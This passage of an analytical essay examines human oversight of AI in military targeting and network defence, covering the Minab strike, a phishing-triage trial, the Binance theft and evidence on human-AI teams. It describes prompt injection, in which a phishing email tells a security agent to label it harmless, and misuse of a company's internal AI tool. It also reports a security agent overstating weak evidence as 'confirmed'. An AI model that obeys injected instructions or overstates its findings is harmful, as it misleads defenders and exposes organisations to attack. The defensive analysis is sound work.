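The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the military develops or fields them. Because the directive concerns what a weapon does, a program that recommends targets for ordinary missiles appears to fall largely outside that review. The missiles at Minab flew to a target that people had approved, so a human was in the loop by the directive's own categories.

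David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. The Pentagon had published nothing, so this was his own assessment, but the other accounts are consistent with it. They also suggest that whether a person made the final decision is the wrong question, because a person can make it with no evidence except the label on the screen.

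Witnesses made a similar point to Congress on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. He also warned that a single design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence.

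Military supporters of AI argue that it gives people more room for judgement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. He has also said humans keep the final authority over what to attack. A Canadian captain who took part in the third DASH event told Henley that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

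The software can certainly free up time, but commanders decide where it goes. Suppose that preparing a target takes four hours and reviewing it takes one. A staff with 1,000 working hours can handle 200 targets. If AI cuts the preparation to five minutes, the same staff has several choices:

| How the staff uses the saved time | Targets handled | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of targets, more review | 200 | almost 5 hours |
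| Same review, more targets | about 920 | 1 hour |
| Less review, many more targets | 3,000 | 15 minutes |

The software is the same in every row of the table. Supporters have the first row in mind and critics have the last, so they can both be right about what AI makes possible. For the first day of the Iran war, the evidence favours the critics. Political leaders demanded an overwhelming attack, and officials said the order left less time to choose targets.

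Speed has a military purpose, and some strategists argue that a side that pauses to review will lose to one that does not. But the number of targets was not the main obstacle to victory in Iran. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, but the war continued. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with success.

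The essay in War on the Rocks accepts that the old kind of review cannot keep up and proposes using AI to improve it. One program could recommend targets while another searches for reasons not to attack, such as a legal problem or an ally's likely reaction. In British practice, a lawyer already assesses whether a strike would be lawful, and a separate policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. The essay acknowledges that questioning the software could take up the time the software saves, and that software which ranks targets may determine which options a commander sees. A critical program would also need its own evidence. If it used the same database as the program it was checking, it would have classified the school in Minab as a base.

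Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, is more concerned with whether anyone checks the result of a decision than with who makes it. He told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies current practice. A military cannot tell whether its tools are helping unless it assesses each operation afterwards. These assessments would also help to settle the argument over approval, as counts of correct and mistaken refusals would for Patriot crews.

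Governments have so far agreed on much vaguer terms. In 2024, the United States and China declared that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Even a written agreement on those terms would have permitted the preparations to board the Chinese ship and the strike on Minab, because people were involved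 in both.

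## Defending computer networks with AI

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. Its analysts work under the same pressures as an air defence crew. An intruder can spread between computers within minutes, hundreds of other alerts may be waiting, and intruders change their methods when one fails. But analysts can usually undo a mistaken response, for example by reconnecting a laptop that turns out to be harmless.

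### From an alert to a disconnected computer

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how two researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university's operations centre and built an AI agent to help with the job. In November 2025, monitoring software detected a computer on the network contacting an outside address. The traffic matched the pattern of a known backdoor, a program that gives an intruder control of a machine.

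At this university, the first-tier analyst is a student, who normally looks things up in several unconnected tools before deciding whether to close such an alert or pass it to someone more experienced. The agent did the lookups itself. It found the connection in the network logs, checked the outside domain with a service that combines 95 malware scanners, traced the traffic to a device and identified the owner. It reported that the computer was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

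The report called the domain a "confirmed" control server for the backdoor, although only 17 of the 95 scanners had flagged the domain and none had flagged its IP address. Those results are a good reason to investigate, but an analyst who read only the conclusion would think the evidence was stronger than it was, much like the officials who read the false report about the Chinese ship.

AI now contributes to every step, although arrangements differ between centres:

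| Step | What AI can do | What a person typically decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flag activity that is unusual or resembles a known attack | Which rules and thresholds to use |
| First sorting | Remove likely false alarms, rank the rest, and in some products close alerts | Whether to close an alert or escalate it |
| Investigation | Collect logs, link related alerts and draft a report | What happened and how far it has spread |
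| Containment | Recommend or carry out the isolation of a machine | Whether the disruption is justified |

The researchers timed themselves on eight real tickets, doing each one both by hand and with the agent. They report an average saving of about 40%, although one ticket took longer with the agent. The agent cut the time by 56% when they had already done the ticket by hand, partly because they knew the case, but by only 4% when they used the agent first. First attempts averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, which supports the reported saving, but these attempts were on different tickets. The researchers were also testing their own tool, one ticket at a time, with no attacker responding to them.

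### Many alerts and few attacks

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of the economics of AI in security work, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000. Some reports give figures well over 10,000. There is no standard way to count them, and the total depends on how sensitive an organisation makes its detection software.

*SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated investigation, reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remain after filtering, and that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each severe one. At 300 alerts a day and 15 minutes each, the work would take 75 hours, or about nine eight-hour shifts without breaks.

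Very few security alerts come from real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 alerts a day would see one such alert every ten days. The share is much higher in some queues. About 12% of the suspicious emails that Microsoft employees reported in one sample were malicious.

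Alert fatigue is the decline in analysts' attention and judgement under a constant stream of mostly false alerts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole categories of alert, skimming the queue for high severity scores, and relying too much on those scores. These habits save time, but an intruder who knows about them can use methods that produce only low-severity alerts.

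The daily average also hides the worst moments. According to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), the most serious failures come from sudden surges that overwhelm analysts. The paper proposes forecasting these surges so that managers can bring in more people beforehand. This should work best for surges that build gradually, but an opponent who wants to overwhelm the team has reason to avoid giving a warning.

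Because attacks are rare, it is also hard to tell how well an AI sorts alerts. If 0.01% of alerts are real, a program that closes every alert will be right 99.99% of the time and create no work for people, but it will miss every attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore argues for judging a program by both the share of attacks it dismisses and the share of alerts it sends to a person.

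Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 main studies they reviewed had tested AI in real operations. Most used public datasets or simulations, which provide little evidence of how analysts behave when the software is wrong.

### The trial of Microsoft's phishing agent

Attackers send phishing emails to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that sorts the emails employees report. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent.

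The trial had 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails, five of which were malicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, without AI. Another 56 first saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious, along with its verdicts and explanations. The remaining 59 got the same order but did not know that it came from an AI. All groups could examine the same evidence, such as screenshots and lists of links. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, which put them under some time pressure. But they had no other tasks, and no opponent adapted to them.

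The emails came from a set of 93, all of which the agent had classified correctly. To study mistakes, Bono reversed some verdicts and attached plausible explanations borrowed from similar emails. Each analyst who saw the agent's verdicts therefore saw one attack labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious". These analysts had been told that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

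Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure was calculated for a different workflow, in which the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and people read only the rest. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 12% of emails are malicious. Under those conditions, people without the agent have to open more than eight emails on average to find one attack, while people with it open only attacks. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of its flags are correct, and 20% of the queue is malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

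The 77% improvement in accuracy refers to the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of "malicious" verdicts that are correct. The trial's results, with the agent's own scores under the same assumptions, are:

| Who decides | "Malicious" verdicts that are right | Hit rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 42% | 79% | 0.53 |
| Perfect agent, with analysts checking its flags | 100% | 88% | 0.93 |
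| Perfect agent alone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% agent, with analysts checking its flags | 88% | 70% | 0.77 |
| 80% agent alone | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

The 77% improvement is the rise in F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93. All of it comes from the agent, since people checking a perfect agent could only make its results worse, and they rejected 12% of its correct warnings. Checking the 80% agent removed some false alarms but also caused attacks to be missed, so the F1 score fell slightly. F1 treats false alarms and missed attacks as about equally bad, which is seldom true in security.

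Analysts who could see the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. They spent 24% less time on harmless ones, although that difference could be due to chance, and their average time across all emails was about the same.

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group (p = 0.001). When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, but 48% of the control group also thought the email was malicious. Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's judgment that an email was malicious. The data are consistent with that, but each analyst saw only one false flag, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

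The 46% is clear evidence of overreliance, though the agent's verdict may not explain all of it. The attack the agent had cleared always came after the first five emails, among many harmless ones, so analysts may have stopped expecting attacks. Comparison with the group that got the same order without verdicts could have separated the two explanations, but the paper's table of errors leaves that group out. An agent's real mistakes may also be harder for people to catch than artificial ones, because an email that fools a good agent is more likely to fool a person too.

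Bono uses the same result to argue that people should not read the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent misses 20% of the attacks. It then clears 882 emails, including about 24 attacks. Analysts who read all 882 would find about 13 of the 24, or one for every 68 emails, and would wrongly mark about 120 harmless emails as malicious. For most organisations this would be a poor use of time, but finding 13 attacks is more than a minimal benefit. Checking a small random sample of cleared emails would at least show whether the agent was getting worse.

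The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports another favourable test, in which 148 participants investigated simulated alerts with or without a product from Dropzone AI. Those with the product were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. The Alliance, an industry association, ran the study with Dropzone, which had an interest in the result, as Microsoft did in Bono's trial. Together, the two studies are good evidence that such tools save analysts time when they work properly. Only Bono's trial shows what happens when they don't, because the published summary of the Alliance's study gives no separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong.

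### How much should people review?

The analysts who rejected correct warnings are an example of a general problem with human review. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models a network with three detectors, which raise an alert if any of them flags an attack. Together they detect 98.4% of attacks, but each has a 5% false-alarm rate, so the combined rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%.

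A reviewer in the model recognises 90% of the real attacks among the alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Reviewing every alert cuts the false-alarm rate from 14.3% to 0.7% (14.3% × 0.05), but it also cuts detection from 98.4% to about 88.5% (98.4% × 0.90), because the reviewer dismisses a tenth of the attacks that the software found.

If people review only a share r of the alerts, software acts on the rest automatically. Detection is then 98.4% × (0.90r + 1 − r), and the false-alarm rate is 14.3% × (0.05r + 1 − r). The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks. In 10,000 events, the results would be:

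| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection | Attacks acted on, out of 200 | Harmless events acted on, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 197 | 1,398 |
| 25% | 95.9% | 192 | 1,066 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 187 | 734 |
| All | 88.5% | 177 | 70 |

Full review misses about 20 attacks but avoids 1,328 needless responses, or 67 for every attack missed. It is worthwhile unless missing an attack does more than 67 times as much harm as a needless response, such as disconnecting a harmless computer.

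Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all. Their formulas do not support this if every error of a given kind does the same harm. Each extra review then brings the same gain and the same loss as the one before, so the best choice is either to review nothing or to review as much as possible. A middle amount could be best if people reviewed the most doubtful alerts first, because later reviews would then be worth less, but the model assumes that people pick alerts at random.

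The numbers are illustrative, as the researchers acknowledge, and they depend heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. In Bono's trial, analysts confirmed 88% of the agent's correct warnings, close to the 90% assumed in the model, but they also confirmed 54% of its false ones, far more than the assumed 5%. At the trial's rates, full review would act on 173 attacks and 755 harmless events, and would avoid only 27 needless responses for each real attack it dismissed. Phishing emails differ from network alerts, and the false warnings in the trial were artificial, so the trial's rates are no better than the model's as a general estimate.

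The result also depends on what happens to unreviewed alerts. In the model, automatic action on them always stops the attack. If automatic action worked less than 90% of the time, more review would increase detection instead of reducing it. In a centre where unreviewed alerts wait, reviewing a quarter of alerts would stop only about 22% of attacks, so more review would clearly help.

A reviewer's errors also depend on how sure they think they need to be. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives the standard rule for choosing a threshold. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, an analyst should investigate whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. An analyst who sees "20% likely" might reasonably think the alert is probably false and close it, although by this rule they should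 investigate it. The researchers simulated the effects of different displays but have not tested them on people.

### Less time to respond

Attackers race to exploit disclosed software flaws before organisations install a fix. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that, in the third quarter of 2026, exploited flaws were attacked an average of three days after disclosure. Attackers can move faster when working attack code is public. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that 91% of exploited flaws with public attack code were exploited within 48 hours.

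Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a fix was released (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Rapid7's estimate differs partly because it measured from disclosure instead. By either measure, organisations are far slower than attackers. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

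AI has also increased the number of flaws that defenders have to consider. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which summarises research by Google, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, or nearly 350 a day. Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026) reports that second-quarter disclosures of high-severity and critical flaws doubled from a year earlier.

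Attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Google. The surge in disclosures has therefore added to defenders' sorting work much faster than it has added dangerous flaws. But Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 it recorded in all of 2025. An AI agent discovered one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure.

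Defenders have less time than they used to for stopping intruders from spreading through a network. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) traces "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report to 29 minutes in its 2026 report, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

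An analyst who needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a severe alert could finish before the average intruder spreads, but only by starting almost immediately. If three other alerts were ahead in the queue at 15 minutes each, the analyst would start 16 minutes after the average intruder had spread. Software that puts the right alert first would help more in this case than software that shortens each investigation by a third. No person could investigate in time to stop the intruder who spread in 27 seconds, so only a defence already in place or an automatic response could work.

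Attackers' AI agents also adapt quickly. Columbus describes one in an Argentine healthcare network that changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. CrowdStrike could study this agent because the attackers had left their files exposed on the internet, so its evidence may leave out more careful attackers. A CrowdStrike executive says AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person.

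CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure because its executives think it has become too short to be useful. That may be true of the fastest attacks, but many intruders still move slowly. Kutscher reports that the median time an intruder stayed in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days in espionage cases. AI also accounts for only part of the threat. It played an operational role in 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked, although CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. These companies sell security products and mostly see attacks on their own customers, so their figures are better evidence of a trend than of how long a typical organisation has to respond.

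The response to an attack can be slow even when detection is fast. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that reports software flaws, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. The institute took 19 minutes to detect it, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Better detection software could have saved at most 19 minutes of those 28 hours or more. The delay was probably longer than a professional team's would have been, because the volunteers had to assemble in person.

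### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's AI tools. The published findings are preliminary and come mainly from Binance.

Preparations began in June, when an engineer tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.

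In September, the attackers approached another employee about a job and sent a coding assignment that contained malware. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that Binance's security software did not detect it. On 20 October, the attackers used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two other engineers' devices. One of these devices had permission to install programs on Binance's systems.

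Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to reach the service that authorises transfers. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026). They also drained other currencies and used a feature of the Ethereum network to keep moving money after Binance had stopped withdrawals. Binance later froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

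The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

Binance says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during the year. If this was the only one it missed, its defenders stopped 57 out of 58, or over 98%. That rate would be excellent against ordinary phishing emails, but here a single failure cost billions. The timing also shows that defenders need more than speed. They had minutes to act during the theft, but they had nine days before it to notice that someone else controlled their engineers' computers.

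The security executive Ori Segal says the new element in the Binance attack was the company's own AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, did not need a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, a summary of the interview. ITPro refers to a flaw in the tool, while The Block says only that the attackers used it. This difference matters for prevention because fixing a flaw would not stop an intruder from misusing access the tool was meant to have.

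Security agents can create the same risk as Binance's tool, which was not necessarily a security product. The university's agent could search network logs and identify the owner of a device. An intruder who took control of such an agent could use it to map the network and choose the next target. If the agent could also isolate machines, the intruder might use it to disconnect the defenders.

An attacker may not need to break in to influence the agent. Security agents read emails, web addresses and logs, which can contain text written by the attacker. Hiding instructions to the AI in this text is called prompt injection. CrowdStrike found malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations, according to TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’*, and some of them generated commands to steal passwords or cryptocurrency. A phishing email could also contain an instruction to classify it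 as harmless. If the agent obeyed and closed the email automatically, no analyst would see it.

Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools, tightened access to them and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. Segal also advises companies to promise in advance that they will not punish employees for reporting a job interview they suspect was fake. Employees may otherwise hesitate to report it, because that means admitting to looking for another job on a work computer.

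## Ways of dividing the decision, and the evidence for them

In the phishing trial, analysts who checked an imperfect agent's warnings did slightly worse than the agent would have done alone. An organisation that pairs a person with an AI normally expects the pair to beat whichever of them is better alone, because otherwise it could use the better one and save the cost of the other. If law or ethics requires a person to do the work, the pair only has to beat the person working alone.

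Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied the stricter test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine tasks that were scored differently. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

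The result depended on who was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

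Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, while less skilled people reject too many of its correct answers. Experts can make the same mistake. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists in which the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, but the radiologists gave its output too little weight.

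The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when choosing among fixed options, as air defence crews and fraud teams do. They gained 0.19 when creating content, although that gain could be due to chance. The analysis cannot show how deadlines or opponents affect pairs, because it did not separate experiments that had them from the rest.

The test is slightly harsh, because researchers know which of the two was better only after seeing the scores, while an organisation that has to choose beforehand will sometimes pick the worse one. The average loss may also be limited to a particular period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss.

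### What changed with stronger AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the studies. In 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

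Pairs came closer to passing the test when people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). Only three of the earlier experiments had assigned parts in advance. The result is a reason to try such divisions more often, but it is weak evidence that they cause the improvement, since those three experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

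Some recent human-AI pairs have outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two working alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such gain among 70 doctors diagnosing difficult cases. The doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% or 85% with a version of GPT-4, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, but neither pairing's score differed reliably from the AI's.

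Whether a human-AI pair can outperform its better member depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) formalizes this condition as a threshold for the correlation between their errors. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 85%. If their errors are unrelated, at least one of them is right in 97% of cases, which leaves plenty of room to improve on the AI alone. If the person is also wrong whenever the AI is wrong, at least one is right in only 85% of cases, so no way of choosing between their answers can beat the AI.

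A person and an AI deciding together also need a way to tell which of them to believe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the AI's confidence separated them better, people using it were more likely to outperform both the AI alone and themselves without it.

### Which cases deserve a person's time

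Under a deferral rule, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. This suits fraud detection because staff are few and most cases are harmless. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer where a model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. Software approves purchases that score under 500 (82% of the total) and rejects those over 617 (3%). Analysts review those in between and a few others.

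The researchers gave three of the retailer's professional fraud analysts real purchases from the middle band. The purchases were past ones, so no fraudster could adapt to the analysts' decisions. Analysts took 79 seconds per purchase without the model's score and 51 seconds with it. Adding explanations of the score raised the time to between 58 and 67 seconds and did not improve decisions. The score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, but analysts still caught only about half of the fraud, and the money lost to errors did not fall significantly.

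Those times appear to include an added ten minutes for each purchase that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. Analysts referred 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it, and that drop would account for 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Practice may also have contributed, because the analysts worked without the score first.

A band based on scores alone treats a cheap purchase like an expensive one. When staff are limited, it makes more sense to rank cases by the loss that each minute of review would avoid:

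chance that the AI is wrong × loss if it is wrong × share of errors that review fixes ÷ minutes of review

| Case | Chance of AI error | Loss | Errors fixed | Review time | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 | 80% | 5 min | 0.48 |
| B | 5% | 100 | 80% | 10 min | 0.40 |

If many cases of both kinds are waiting, analysts should review those like A first, although an error in B causes ten times the loss. In ten minutes, they can review two cases like A and avoid a loss of 4.8, or review one like B and avoid 4.0. But if only one of each is waiting and the shift ends in ten minutes, B is the better choice, because reviewing A avoids only 2.4 and leaves five minutes unused.

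The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do by overturning correct answers. If they overturn 5% of correct answers, and each such mistake does as much harm as an AI error, A's score falls to 0.41. Because the AI is right about B 95% of the time, the expected loss from overturning a correct answer on B (4.75) then exceeds the loss that review avoids (4.0). If the reviewer's mistake causes a loss of only 10, such as a delayed payment, B still scores 0.35.

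Reviewers also differ in the share of errors they fix. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three security analysts judged the same queue of alerts. One escalated 62% of them, and the others 17% and 24%.

A deferral rule can account for such differences, but it must also keep within each person's workload limit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out that existing methods would send every case to the best analyst. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how likely each analyst was to be right about each case, then searched for the assignments that would minimize the cost of errors within those limits. This reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in simulated fraud work, though the nine analysts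 were also simulated and did not tire or change their habits.

### How an opponent defeats the ranking

The ranking relies on the AI's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, so it fails when a disguise makes the AI confidently wrong. Suppose a disguised case would cause a loss of 100, but the AI estimates its chance of error at 0.1%. The case scores 0.008 and goes to the bottom of the list. The AI's actual chance of error is 100%, so the case should score 8, twenty times the score of B.

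The opponent can also fill the top of the list with harmless decoys. Twelve an hour that look like case A would take up all of one analyst's time, so the analyst would never reach case B.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed that small changes to inputs can send cases to less suitable decision-makers or overload one the attacker chooses. They also built a more robust deferral rule, which performed well against these attacks on standard datasets. Its guarantees cover input changes up to a set size, so they do not protect against an opponent who sends more cases.

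Some human time should therefore go to cases chosen at random, whatever their scores. Random review helped to deter attacks in the inspection game, and it is also needed to keep the AI's estimates accurate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigated the claims its model rated most suspicious. The model could fail to learn what fraud looked like, because it never received results for other claims. It learned correctly when the insurer chose claims at random but gave suspicious ones a higher chance of selection.

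Rejected cases need sampling as well. A retailer that declines a purchase doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent, so it can learn how often its rejections are wrong only by investigating some of them or by approving some purchases it would otherwise decline.

Random checks find attacks slowly. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that the share of fraud they find rises only in proportion to the number of checks. Suppose a team receives 1,000 cases a day, reviews the 90 with the highest scores and picks ten of the other 910 at random. If reviewers recognise 80% of disguised attacks, an opponent who sends one a day will go undetected for about 114 days on average. Picking the ten at random from the 91 remaining cases with the largest possible losses would cut this to about 11 days, if the attack is among those 91.

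### A first judgment before advice

Some designs change how the person and the AI work on a case once the person has it. In one, the operator must answer before seeing the AI's advice. This reduced overreliance in the alien clinic study, and it also gives the team a second opinion that the AI has not influenced.

Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, with unrelated errors and two possible answers. They agree in 71% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 96% of those. The team can spend most of its time on the other 29%. If an opponent cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%, disagreements rise to 44%. The team can notice the increase within a shift, long before it learns which answers were right.

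The evidence that answering before seeing the AI's view improves decisions is mixed. In the diagnosis trial, doctors who answered first scored about the same overall as those who saw the AI's view first, but 8.9 percentage points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was also supposed to analyse each case independently, but the doctor's answer seemed to influence its analysis, which would make it much less useful as a second opinion. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three broadly similar measures, meant to make people think before accepting advice, failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

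Answering first took the doctors 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the procedure. Under the timers in the alien clinic, it took about 14 seconds longer. For an air defence operator handling 55 flags in an hour, an extra 14 seconds per flag would add up to nearly 13 minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective measures the most frustrating. An opponent can exploit this by sending so many cases that operators enter any first answer just to see the advice. A disguise that fools both the person and the AI also defeats the design, because their agreement makes a wrong answer look safer.

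### Drawing attention without giving an answer

An AI aid can alert the operator to an important case without recommending an action. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, from amateurs to masters. At critical moments, the AI showed the best move, warned only that the moment was important, or gave no help.

Showing players the move helped them most on that move, but they made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them. Players who received only a warning thought harder and also played better afterwards. The warning alone gave experts over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, and gave novices less. The AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment does not show how players would cope with an AI that someone had tampered with.

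A warning saves little time, because the operator still has to work out the answer. In the earlier example, where a person needed 40 seconds to judge a case and 5 to follow advice, responding to a warning would take up to 35 seconds longer than following a recommendation. Poulidis and colleagues accept that a recommendation is better when a pilot must avoid a collision at once.

A false warning cannot push the operator towards a particular wrong answer, which is an advantage under attack. But operators will relax when no warning appears, so an opponent who can suppress the warning benefits.

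The AI can also remove some of the options and leave the person to choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues report in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* that this can help people do better in tasks with a series of decisions than either they or the AI would alone. Reading a shorter list should also save time. But an opponent could cause the AI to remove the right option, as when a rule meant to filter out clutter deletes a real aircraft from the display.

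### A second source

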